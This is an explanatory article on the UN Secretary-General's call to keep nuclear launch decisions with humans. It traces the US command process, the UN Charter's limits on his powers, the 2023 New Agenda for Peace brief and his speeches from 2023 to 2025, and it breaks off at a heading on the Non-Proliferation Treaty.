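# The UN Secretary-General's call to keep nuclear launch decisions with humans

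## What is a nuclear launch decision, and what can a Secretary-General ask of states?

António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) since 2017, has said repeatedly in speeches since 2023 that humans, not machines, must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. This call concerns nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. His July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, contains no such sentence, though the call is easily misattributed to it. The call comes as armed forces are rapidly bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into all their operations, potentially including nuclear ones, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that the Washington-based Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026.

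The scope of the Secretary-General's call depends on what a "decision" to use nuclear weapons includes, and the UN Charter determines whether states have to follow the call.

### From warning to launch

Every nuclear-armed state needs some way to learn of an attack, choose a response and get orders to its forces. Specialists use the term nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for the people, procedures and systems that do this. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the American version as a patchwork that grew over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them serve an "always/never" requirement, which means the forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the President orders,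 and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without his authority.

This section follows the US process for deciding on a nuclear launch because the United States has published a good deal about it. The hardest case is an attack with missiles already in flight.

Much of the choosing in a nuclear launch decision happens years before any crisis. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how a US President's written guidance passes to the Secretary of Defense, then to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and finally to military planners who match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is the "black book", a menu of strike options that stays near the President at all times. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, keep revising it, for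 example by removing Russian missile silos that have been dismantled. AI could enter at this stage, where targeting software would help determine which options a President sees. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, find that discussion of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) centres on strategic warning, targeting and decision support.

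**Sensors.** The first information about a missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after liftoff. Ground stations process the signal and send it to STRATCOM in Nebraska, the joint US-Canadian warning command (NORAD) in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts then track the missiles, but they would not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch. AI could sift this data faster than people can, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that it might give leaders more time to respond.

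**Warning assessment.** Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM have to judge how confident they are that sensor signals show an attack under way. They compare two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. An AI system that helped classify the signals could report an attack that does not exist or miss a real one. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely indicated an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. A machine-learning system would also have little training data, because there have been so few nuclear crises, and an adversary who corrupted that data could skew the system's output in ways that operators might find hard to trace.

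**Advice.** If confidence is high enough, officers add more people to the call until it includes the President. Knight-Boyle distinguishes this emergency conference, in which officials discuss what is happening, from the formal nuclear decision conference, which begins once the President wants to talk about nuclear options. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief him on those options. AI could be used as decision support, to summarise the situation or recommend a course of action. Su and colleagues report studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed a potential to push towards escalation. But the paper they cite for this dates from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

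**The leader's decision.** The US President alone decides whether to launch. He may take advice or ignore it, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. He can pick an option from the black book, ask for a new one if time permits, or wait to see whether the warheads land. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine near the US coast. Some analysts estimate that the mechanical and administrative steps would leave the President less than ten minutes to decide. He could therefore have to decide before radars have confirmed what the satellites detected.

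The same authority covers a first strike. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a President who proposed a strike unprompted would not have to decide before incoming missiles landed. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then have time to ask why they were discussing a strike at all.

The plainest reading of the call is that it applies to this step and would rule out a machine making the choice in the leader's place. Its implications are much less clear for software that shaped the warning or advice the leader relied on.

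**Authentication.** The President proves his identity to the command centre by reading a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The card doesn't unlock any weapon, so the popular notion that he carries "the nuclear codes" is wrong. AI is relevant to this step mainly as a threat, and Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled deception among the things that NC3 has to withstand. AI could also be used to help verify messages. The US Congress had that possibility in mind when it wrote into its defence law for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities".

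**Transmission.** The command centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the time of launch, and codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it could take a minute. It travels by land line, radio, satellite or airborne command post, so it can still get through if one route fails. AI could support these networks, but an attacker could also use it to disrupt the orders they carry.

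Launch crews check the codes in the launch order against a sealed card from a locked safe. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and each crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The missiles could launch within two minutes of the order. A submarine launch takes about 15 minutes and reportedly requires four officers. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile after launch.

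Automating this last step would remove less human judgement than one might expect. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker have effectively no idea why the order came, so they have no basis for deciding whether it is lawful. They confirm that it is genuine. But replacing them with software would still remove the last people able to refuse, and the same American law names "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decision as a principle that AI should leave intact.

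A system has a "human in the loop" if it cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The Arms Control Association contrasts this with a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but whose approval the system does not need. A missile force that waits for an order has a human in the loop, while one that would fire after a warning unless somebody intervened would have a human on the loop. The difference could matter a great deal in a ten-minute crisis.

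Not every state arranges these steps as the United States does. Su and colleagues stress that NC3 is opaque and varies a good deal between states; in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. In India, the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority holds the power to authorise use, and a separate executive council supplies the inputs. But experts they cite found some features in every nuclear-armed state, including an affirmative decision to use the weapons, high-level deliberation, and data from both people and computers. All nine states therefore have a decision that a demand about "the decision" could apply to, even if outsiders cannot say exactly who takes part in it.

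### What the Charter allows

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, still sets out what each part of it may do. *Chapter XV* of the Charter covers the Secretary-General. Under Article 97, the General Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council, and he serves as "chief administrative officer". Under Article 98, he acts in that capacity at meetings of the main UN bodies, performs other functions they entrust to him, and reports to the Assembly every year. Article 99 lets him take political initiative of his own by bringing to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security.

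None of this lets him give a state an order. He can bring a danger before the Security Council or urge the General Assembly to adopt a standard, but the Council decides whether to act and the states vote on the standard. The Assembly can't give him the power to bind states over their weapons, because it doesn't have that power itself. Articles 10 and 11 allow it to discuss disarmament and make recommendations. The Security Council makes the binding decisions on peace and security, and under Article 25 all member states agree to carry them out. A Secretary-General who wants humans to keep control of nuclear weapons can argue for it in public, recommend it to states, and offer his help if they negotiate.

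Five of the Security Council's fifteen members are permanent: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Under Article 27, any decision that goes beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The same five are the "nuclear-weapon States" recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The founders gave the permanent seats to the leading wartime allies and signed the Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so they did not plan this overlap. Any one of the five could block a binding Council decision on how states control their nuclear weapons, or a Charter amendment that took the veto away. Each can also veto a candidate for Secretary-General, so nobody reaches the office over the objection of a permanent member whose arsenal he may later want to criticise.

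India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto in the Security Council, and a Council decision could in principle bind them. In the General Assembly, each of the nine nuclear-armed states has one vote, like every other member. The majority can outvote them there, but the resulting resolution would not be binding.

### How much each kind of text weighs

Discussion of AI and nuclear weapons at the UN draws on very different documents, and a sentence can sound equally firm in all of them. Ranked from the most authority to the least, they are:

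| Text | Who stands behind it | What it means for a state |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that join it | A legal duty, for those states only |
| Summit pact | Heads of state and government | A political commitment |
| General Assembly resolution | The states that vote for it | A recommendation |
| Policy brief | The Secretary-General, at the invitation of states | A proposal to negotiate over |
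| Speech | The Secretary-General | An argument |

Only the treaty in this table is legally binding. A summit pact ranks above an ordinary resolution because leaders endorse it and it usually has wide agreement, but the Pact for the Future, the outcome document of the UN's 2024 summit, is a General Assembly resolution and binds nobody. The policy brief ranks above the speech for procedural reasons, because states had asked for the brief and had a negotiation in which to use it.

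States can choose not to join a treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the newer treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which has been in force since 2021. The top row of the table is empty for the Secretary-General's call because Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

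### From the anniversary declaration to the Summit of the Future

The 2023 policy brief was part of a process that states had begun. In September 2020, their leaders adopted a declaration to mark the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary (General Assembly resolution 75/1). They pledged to promote peace and prevent conflicts, and asked the Secretary-General for recommendations. Guterres responded in 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, a report on how to make international cooperation work better. The Assembly then set the arrangements for a 2024 Summit of the Future in resolution 76/307. States invited Guterres to contribute recommendations to the preparations, and in 2023 he issued eleven policy briefs, each on a different part of the agenda.

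*A New Agenda for Peace* is the ninth policy brief. Its title recalls *An Agenda for Peace*, which the UN published in 1992, when better relations after the Cold War made agreement in the Security Council easier. Guterres acknowledged that this unity of purpose had waned, and that the UN is "shaped fundamentally by the willingness of its Member States to cooperate". He presented the brief as one "input" to the summit. States could accept, rewrite or omit its recommendations. They negotiated the text of the Pact for the Future among themselves and adopted it in September 2024.

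## What does the New Agenda for Peace say about AI and nuclear weapons?

The *New Agenda for Peace* discusses both AI and nuclear weapons, but it does not call for humans to decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Guterres made that call in his speeches. The official text, UN document A/77/CRP.1/Add.8, dated 3 July 2023, has 89 numbered paragraphs and twelve "actions" with boxes of recommendations to states. None of them contains the demand or a milder version, such as a request that states keep a human in the loop in nuclear command.

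The United Nations also published a designed edition in July 2023, without paragraph numbers. Its passages on nuclear weapons and AI match the official text, so it doesn't contain the demand either.

### What Guterres asked of nuclear-armed states

Action 1 has the title "Eliminate nuclear weapons". In paragraph 57, Guterres writes that arms control is eroding and that "a qualitative race in nuclear armaments" has begun, which means that states are competing over how good their weapons are as well as how many they have. He welcomes the statement of January 2022 in which the five permanent members of the Security Council affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one. But he adds that reducing risk is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He then makes five recommendations:

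- All states should recommit to a world free of nuclear weapons, and reverse the erosion of norms against their spread and use.
- Until the weapons are gone, states that possess them should commit never to use them. These states should also take steps to avoid mistakes or miscalculations, become more transparent, speed up the disarmament they have already promised, rely less on nuclear weapons in their security strategies, and talk to each other about stability and further cuts.
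- The states with the largest arsenals, in practice the United States and Russia, should negotiate further limits and reductions on strategic weapons.
- The Security Council should commit to punitive measures against any use of nuclear weapons or threat to use them.
- States should meet the highest standards of nuclear safeguards (the inspections that check whether anyone is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons), keep those standards up to date with technology, and do more to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups.

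A commitment never to use nuclear weapons goes much further than the call to keep launch decisions with humans, because a state that honored it would never launch at all. It is also much harder for a nuclear-armed state to accept. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that a state might use its weapons, at least in retaliation, and this commitment would rule out even that. A government can keep a human in charge of launch without giving up deterrence. Guterres included the commitment in the brief but left out the demand for human control, which nuclear-armed states would probably find easier to accept.

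Guterres put interim measures in the same recommendation as the commitment never to use nuclear weapons. One of these measures, avoiding mistakes, only matters while the weapons exist and forces stand ready to launch them, and a clause on human control would have fitted next to it. Perhaps the clause is missing because specifying who should decide on nuclear use seems to concede that somebody may, which would have undercut the larger demand, but the interim measures make that explanation not very convincing.

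The recommendations in Action 1 come closest to addressing AI in nuclear command where they mention mistakes and miscalculations. An AI warning system that reported a non-existent attack could cause such a mistake. But Guterres doesn't specify how states should avoid mistakes. A government could follow the recommendation by requiring a person to approve every launch, taking its missiles off high alert, or setting up a direct line to its adversary. It could even argue that using AI follows the recommendation, because AI would catch errors that tired officers make. The recommendation therefore doesn't require a human to make the launch decision.

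In paragraph 42, on managing crises, Guterres writes that the confidence-building and crisis arrangements of the Cold War helped prevent nuclear catastrophe but have deteriorated over the past decade. He wants "durable and enforceable mechanisms, in particular among nuclear powers", that can withstand shocks. He also considers it critical that states become more open about their "military posture and doctrines, including those related to new technologies". For nuclear command, that could mean a state telling others whether it uses AI for early warning or targeting. Since outsiders know so little about these systems, even a partial disclosure could be useful. But transparency doesn't limit what a state may do, and a government could be fully open about having missiles that launch automatically after a detected attack.

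Under Action 2, Guterres offers his "good offices", the UN's term for his work as an impartial go-between. States could use them to set up crisis communications and to manage incidents at sea, in the air, in cyberspace and in space before they escalate. This too might give leaders better information in a nuclear crisis, but each state would still decide how it makes launch decisions.

### Where the brief connects technology with nuclear weapons

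Guterres links new technologies to nuclear weapons most directly in paragraph 72, which opens Action 11 on the "weaponization of emerging domains". He wants national and international governance frameworks to deal with the risks of converging technologies, "including their intersection with other threats, such as nuclear weapons". Two sentences earlier, he lists "human control" alongside accuracy, reliability and algorithmic bias as issues that raise human rights and privacy concerns.

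Guterres did not combine the two phrases into a demand for human control of nuclear weapons, though someone skimming the paragraph could easily do so. The paragraph is about new technologies in general, and the rest of Action 11 covers cyberspace, outer space, autonomous weapons, AI and biotechnology. Each of these has its own box of recommendations, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. The recommendations under Action 1 do not mention AI. The brief identifies the problem of AI in nuclear command in half a sentence, but it contains no proposal for solving it that diplomats could adopt.

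Paragraph 75 is the best evidence that the brief calls for humans to keep control of nuclear launch decisions. In it, Guterres writes that international law should ban machines that can choose to kill people with no human involved, which he calls "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Such machines would include a computer that could launch nuclear missiles without anyone's approval.

The context suggests the opposite, because the paragraph comes under the heading "Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", a term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. An intercontinental missile is not normally one of these, because planners choose its target in advance. The recommendation that follows also builds on existing multilateral negotiations. States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional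 Weapons, and conventional weapons by definition exclude nuclear ones.

The recommendation is also narrower than the paragraph. Guterres asks states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 prohibiting autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. On a strict reading, the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

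Requiring human "oversight" is also weaker than requiring a human decision. Suppose a state automated its nuclear launch system but had an officer watching who could stop it. That officer would be a human on the loop, so the state could claim human oversight even though no person had decided to launch. So even if states extended the proposed ban to nuclear weapons, it might permit an arrangement that the Secretary-General's call would rule out.

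Paragraph 76 deals with the effects of AI on peace and security. Guterres is concerned about how widely AI is spreading, how opaque it is and how fast it is changing. He suggests that states consider a new global body to reduce the risks, and that they could learn from the UN's civil aviation agency, its climate science panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He cites the nuclear agency as a model for governing AI, and makes no proposal in paragraph 76 about AI in nuclear weapons.

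The New Agenda for Peace recommends that states adopt national strategies for the responsible design and use of AI, and agree on a global framework for data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. It also recommends that they develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI through a multilateral process that involves industry, academia and civil society. This last recommendation is the most relevant to the call, because nuclear command is a military application. A state that wanted a rule on human control of nuclear launch could have cited the brief to support holding such talks, but the brief does not propose the rule.

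Under Action 12, Guterres suggests another possible venue, the UN's disarmament bodies, including the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He recommends reforming them, partly so that they can review developments in science and technology and their possible effects on disarmament. He acknowledges that some disarmament institutions have been deadlocked for more than two decades, so a state that wanted quick action would probably have used another forum.

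Other passages mention both subjects without connecting them. In paragraph 17, Guterres traces the military use of technology "from sharpened stones to atom splitting" and describes AI's potential for harm as unpredictable. In paragraph 86, he lists nuclear weapons and "technology run amok" as separate possible causes of global devastation. In paragraph 7, he writes that "the political decisions and actions of human beings" can sustain or crush hopes for peace, and that war is always a choice. He is describing political responsibility for war there, not asking states to keep machines out of such decisions.

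In *Launching New Agenda for Peace Policy Brief*, his presentation of the agenda in New York on 20 July, Guterres (2023) discussed nuclear weapons and AI separately, placing nuclear weapons in the first of five priority areas and AI in the fourth. He said nuclear-armed states must commit never to use their nuclear weapons, and he repeated his requests for a treaty on autonomous weapons and a process on military AI. He did not say that humans must make decisions on nuclear use.

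### How the Secretariat prepared the brief

In November 2021, the General Assembly asked Guterres to consult widely on the proposals in *Our Common Agenda*. According to a United Nations page on the preparations, the invitation to the UN system to develop a "New Agenda for Peace" came out of thematic consultations in February and March 2022.

An annex to the United Nations text gives figures for the consultations. The Secretariat approached every member state and more than 50 regional organisations. It received written submissions from 33 states (about one in six UN members), three groups of states, and ten regional and other organisations. Officials met ambassadors from each of the UN's five regional groups and held three expert consultations with states, including one on reducing strategic risks and transnational threats. An open call to civil society brought in nearly 100 submissions from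 academics, other individuals and more than 80 organisations. Within the UN, more than 200 people took part in over a dozen thematic consultations, on topics including disarmament and new technologies.

Most nuclear-armed states submitted comments. The United Nations page lists submissions from 31 states, including China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel and North Korea aren't listed, though the United States belongs to NATO and the G7, which both made submissions. States could ask the Secretariat not to post their submissions, so an unlisted state may still have commented.

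Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its article *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, published on the day of the launch, lists eleven states whose submissions specifically raised autonomous weapons, or military uses of AI and emerging technologies: Austria, Belgium, China, France, Japan, Kenya, Norway, Portugal, Qatar, Russia and Switzerland. Three of them (China, France and Russia) have nuclear weapons. Being on the list doesn't show that a state wanted new restrictions, since a government can also raise autonomous weapons to argue against a treaty. The article also groups all these technologies together, so it doesn't show whether any of the eleven asked for human control of nuclear launch.

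In its submission, Stop Killer Robots asked Guterres to stress the urgent need for a treaty on autonomous weapons that would ensure "meaningful human control over the use of force". The treaty he recommended is also about autonomous weapons, although "the use of force", taken literally, includes a nuclear strike. His recommendation includes the words "human control" but omits "over the use of force". The campaign may have influenced him, though he had called for action on these weapons before the consultations. At the time of the launch, according to the campaign, some 90 states supported a legal instrument and a minority of heavily armed states was blocking it.

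NATO, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and France, wanted the brief to increase cooperation on "emerging and disruptive technologies" and to reflect the importance of setting norms. In a separate paragraph, it asked Guterres to stress the importance of arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, and blamed Russia, China, North Korea and other states for eroding them.

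Another submission, *Development of a "New Agenda for Peace"*, objected to the Secretariat's approach and insisted that any such agenda result from an intergovernmental process, in which states would negotiate the text. The Secretariat consulted states instead, and Guterres then issued the brief as his own recommendations. A clause missing from a negotiated text may mean that some government refused it, but Guterres didn't need any government's approval for what he included. He recommended that nuclear-armed states give up any use of their weapons, which all nine had reason to dislike, so he could also have recommended that humans keep control of launch decisions.

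Maya Ungar, in a September 2023 analysis on The Global Observatory's *New Agenda for Peace* page, offers a more general explanation for what the brief leaves out. She finds that Guterres set a clear vision for reform without detailing how to achieve it, and attributes this caution to his belief that the UN should support member states' decisions, not make them. Her explanation fits the passage on technologies that intersect with nuclear weapons, where he identified a risk and left the remedy to governments. It fits the rest of the brief less well, because he recommended a particular kind of treaty on autonomous weapons, with a deadline, and asked nuclear-armed states never to use their weapons. Neither the brief nor its annexes explain the omission. Guterres may have decided against such a clause, or he and his staff may not have considered one.

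### The earlier texts behind the brief

Guterres had treated nuclear weapons and new military technologies as separate subjects since at least May 2018, when he launched his disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2018), at the University of Geneva. Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda* describes its three priorities. "Disarmament to save humanity" covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, "disarmament that saves lives" covers conventional arms, and "disarmament for future generations" covers new military technologies.

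This is the same division as in 2023, when nuclear weapons went into Action 1 and AI into Action 11. Guterres was worried about AI at the time, and warned in his launch speech (published by UNA-UK, the British association of UN supporters) that AI and autonomous systems were enabling new weapons that challenge existing laws. One of the chapters may still connect AI with nuclear weapons. But in paragraph 57 of the brief, Guterres cites the 2018 agenda on nuclear weapons for the view that the threat they pose to humanity must motivate states to eliminate them.

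In 2024, twelve states drew on *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report, for a disarmament resolution. They emphasised the report's renewed commitment to a world free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. They chose what suited a resolution on disarmament, so their emphasis does not reflect everything the report covers.

The third text, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism's *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), came out a few months before the brief. Guterres had set up the board, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, to build on *Our Common Agenda*. In paragraph 38 of the brief, he writes that his proposals take the board's recommendations "into consideration", but he doesn't specify which ones or whether he accepted them.

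Because this acknowledgement is so general, the board's recommendations on AI or nuclear weapons are part of the *New Agenda for Peace* only where Guterres wrote them into his own text. The same is true of the documents from 2018 and 2021. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in any of the three would be evidence of where the idea came from, but it should still be cited to the document that contains it.

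### What a 2024 draft resolution took from the brief

States could also use the brief outside the negotiations for the Pact for the Future. On 14 October 2024, almost fifteen months after the launch, twelve states without nuclear weapons submitted the UN General Assembly's *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (2024), draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.34, to the First Committee, where the Assembly negotiates and first votes on disarmament resolutions. The sponsors were Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Eswatini, Ireland, Kiribati, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, San Marino and South Africa.

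In the preamble, the sponsors recalled the disarmament recommendations of the *New Agenda for Peace* and singled out two passages from Action 1. One is the statement that the existential threat from nuclear weapons must motivate states to work towards eliminating them. The other is the recommendation that states recommit to a world without nuclear weapons and reverse the erosion of norms against their spread and use. They did not single out the demand that nuclear-armed states commit never to use their weapons, although their first operative paragraph condemns all nuclear threats.

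The draft has 32 operative paragraphs and does not mention AI or human control, but several paragraphs concern the conditions in which a leader might have to decide on a launch. The sponsors urged the five nuclear-weapon States to take all their operational weapons off high alert. They also asked for "legal and procedural safeguards" to reduce the risk of a nuclear detonation by accident, miscalculation or design. Requiring a person to approve every launch would be such a safeguard, but the sponsors did not propose it.

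The twelve's draft was about carrying out disarmament commitments, mostly ones that states had made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI was a separate subject, so the omission does not show that the twelve opposed human control or thought it unimportant. The draft suggests instead that governments that agreed with Guterres on disarmament found his case for eliminating nuclear weapons the useful part of his brief.

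## When did the Secretary-General call for humans to decide, and in what words?

Guterres made the earliest known call on 18 July 2023, two days before he launched the *New Agenda for Peace*. By April 2026 he had repeated it at least five times, to the Security Council, the General Assembly, an arms control conference in Washington and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His wording varied. In most versions he said that humans must control or make the decision, but in one he said only that they must answer for it. In only two did he add that the demand applies until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

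### The first instance

In July 2023 the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, told the Council that the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons was "deeply alarming", and mentioned biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics in the same sentence. He had been talking about AI since 2017, when he told the General Assembly that it would have a dramatic impact on development, work and society.

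Late in the speech, the Secretary-General previewed four recommendations from his upcoming policy brief, three on governing AI and one on a treaty against autonomous weapons. He then urged states, "in addition to the recommendations of the New Agenda for Peace", to agree on the general principle that "human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons" and that states should never withdraw them.

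The best evidence that the call and the brief are separate is that Guterres, who issued both, used the words "in addition to". The official text of the brief is dated 3 July, so he presumably knew on 18 July that the principle was not in it. He had certainly thought of the idea by the time he launched the brief. But he or his speechwriters may have come up with it in the two weeks after the text was ready, while preparing for a debate on AI, which would explain why the brief omits it.

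The Secretary-General wanted a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but on nuclear weapons he asked only for agreement on a principle. He wanted states to negotiate over that principle from the beginning, and called the Summit of the Future "an ideal opportunity for decisions on many of these inter-related issues".

Guterres gave part of this speech in French, but he delivered the sentence on nuclear weapons in English, so the English wording is original. An earlier version may exist, since he had spoken about both subjects for years before combining them here.

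### Why readers credit the call to the brief

Guterres next made the call on 26 September 2023, at the General Assembly's meeting for the International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons. In *Secretary-General Urges Nuclear Weapons Consigned to History amid ‘Worrisome’ Arms Race*, he demanded that the nuclear-weapon States meet their disarmament obligations and commit never to use the weapons, that all states strengthen the treaties against them, and that governments return to dialogue. He said this dialogue must cover the connection between nuclear weapons and technologies such as AI, and that humans must always be "in control of and responsible for any decision to use nuclear ...".

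In his next sentence he said that disarmament and conflict prevention were at the heart of the "recently launched policy brief", which he presented as a fresh chance to free the world of nuclear weapons. In July he had told his audience that the call was in addition to the brief's recommendations. He didn't say this in September, and only a paragraph break separates the two subjects in the UN's transcript. Someone taking notes could easily have recorded the call as part of the *New Agenda for Peace*.

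The Daily Tribune, a newspaper in the Philippines, reprinted excerpts from the speech as *New arms race brewing*. It put almost every sentence on its own line, so the call and the praise of the brief look even closer together, like consecutive items in a list.

The reprint's punctuation also changes the meaning of the call. It says humans must be "in control of, and responsible for any decision to use, nuclear weapons". The extra commas mean that humans must control the weapons themselves, while in the UN's version they must control the decision. The newspaper's reading is closer to what Guterres said in July, but the difference is hard to hear in speech. The UN's press release is still the better text to quote because it comes from the speaker's own organisation, although the UN notes that it is not an official record either.

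Guterres issued a separate written message for the same International Day. According to UN News' *Only way to end nuclear risk ‘is to eliminate nuclear weapons’* (2023), he repeated in it that disarmament is central to the brief. He mentioned the brief again in two speeches on nuclear weapons in 2024, one of which also contains the call for humans to decide on nuclear launches.

In these speeches, however, Guterres cited the brief for disarmament, conflict prevention and the elimination of nuclear weapons, all of which are in it, and never for human control of nuclear decisions. The brief's recommendation on autonomous weapons probably adds to the confusion, because it contains the phrase "human control". Readers who half remember that phrase, and know that he made both demands in the same month, have little reason to check whether both are in the brief.

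### Three speeches in 2024

The call had not yet become a fixed part of how Guterres talked about nuclear weapons. In March 2024 Japan convened a Security Council debate on nuclear disarmament, where the call would have fitted well, and he left it out. Guterres, in *Disarmament Now Only Viable Path to Vanquish Senseless, Suicidal Shadow*, asked the nuclear-weapon States for six things:

- to resume dialogue and build confidence;
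- to stop threatening to use the weapons;
- to reaffirm their moratoria on nuclear testing;
- to turn their disarmament commitments into action;
- to agree that none of them would use nuclear weapons first;
- to reduce their arsenals, with the United States and Russia leading.

He came closest to the call under the first item, where he asked for measures on "the nexus between nuclear weapons and new technologies and domains". Such a measure could be a rule that humans must decide, but it could equally be an exchange of information about satellites. He also warned that an accidental launch was "one mistake, one miscalculation, one rash act away", but did not mention machines as a possible cause.

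In June, in *Secretary-General's video message to the Annual Conference of the Arms Control Association*, Guterres (2024) again asked for dialogue, an end to threats, testing moratoria, progress on disarmament, no first use, and a successor to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. This time he also said that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, all countries must agree that any decision to use them is "made by humans, not machines or algorithms".

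This is the clearest version of the call because he said both what he wanted to exclude and what he wanted to keep. The UN dates the message 7 June 2024, but *The Guardian* reported it on 6 June. The video's file name includes the date 23 May, which suggests that Guterres recorded it two weeks before the conference. The Asia Business Daily's *UN Secretary-General Warns of 'AI Nuclear War Risk'* repeated *The Guardian*'s report, including that the United States, Britain and France had pledged human control two years earlier while Russia and China had not.

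The Secretary-General also praised the *New Agenda for Peace* in this message, several lines before the call. He listed the brief alongside his 2018 disarmament agenda as a text with disarmament at its centre.

On 19 December 2024, Guterres told the Security Council that integrating AI with nuclear weapons was particularly alarming and potentially disastrous. "We must avoid it at all costs," he said, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). The United States had convened the debate, which was about AI, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it.

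A ban on integrating AI with nuclear weapons goes further than the call to keep launch decisions with humans. Under that call, a government could still use AI to sort satellite data or compare strike options. The ban might rule that out too, depending on whether "nuclear weapons" means only the missiles and warheads or the whole system that warns of an attack and carries orders. Guterres did not say which he meant.

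He did mention human control a few sentences later. He said the fate of humankind must never be left "to the black box of an algorithm" and that humans "must always retain control over decision-making functions". Those decisions surely include a nuclear launch, since he had just been speaking about nuclear weapons. But he had also been speaking about target selection and cyberattacks, and he repeated the line about decision-making functions almost word for word when discussing military AI in general in his message to the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics.

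The December speech is therefore good evidence that the Secretary-General had a broader worry, but weak evidence that he made this call. The UN's press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, reports his warning about integration but omits his line about decision-making functions, so even his general demand for control is missing.

### Two versions in one week

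Guterres repeated the call twice in September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual high-level meetings. He did so first on 24 September, at another Security Council debate on AI, convened by the Republic of Korea. He asked states to preserve human control and judgment in every use of force, and repeated his request for a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he then said that any decision on using nuclear weapons "must rest with humans", not machines.

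As in July 2023, he treated nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons as separate subjects in the same speech. He probably would not have made the second demand if he had thought a treaty on autonomous weapons would also settle who launches nuclear missiles.

The UN's two accounts of this speech quote only the end of the sentence and paraphrase the rest differently. The press summary refers to any decision on nuclear use. Mishra's UN News report, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, refers to "decisions on nuclear weapons", which could include decisions to build or deploy them. The press summary's narrower paraphrase fits Guterres's other speeches better.

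On 26 September Guterres addressed the General Assembly's meeting on eliminating nuclear weapons, where he had made the call on the same date two years earlier. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the Plenary Meeting on the International Day*, he said that states possessing nuclear weapons must make sure that humans always keep "full responsibility and accountability" for any decision to use them. He spoke of "new technologies" but didn't mention AI, machines or algorithms. His examples of new dangers were cyberspace, outer space, hypersonic missiles and deep-sea drones.

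The Secretary-General included the call in a list of practical steps, along with renewed dialogue, greater transparency, ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, and further cuts by the United States and Russia. He acknowledged that these steps alone would not rid the world of nuclear weapons, but he thought that goal was impossible without them.

### Taking the call to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

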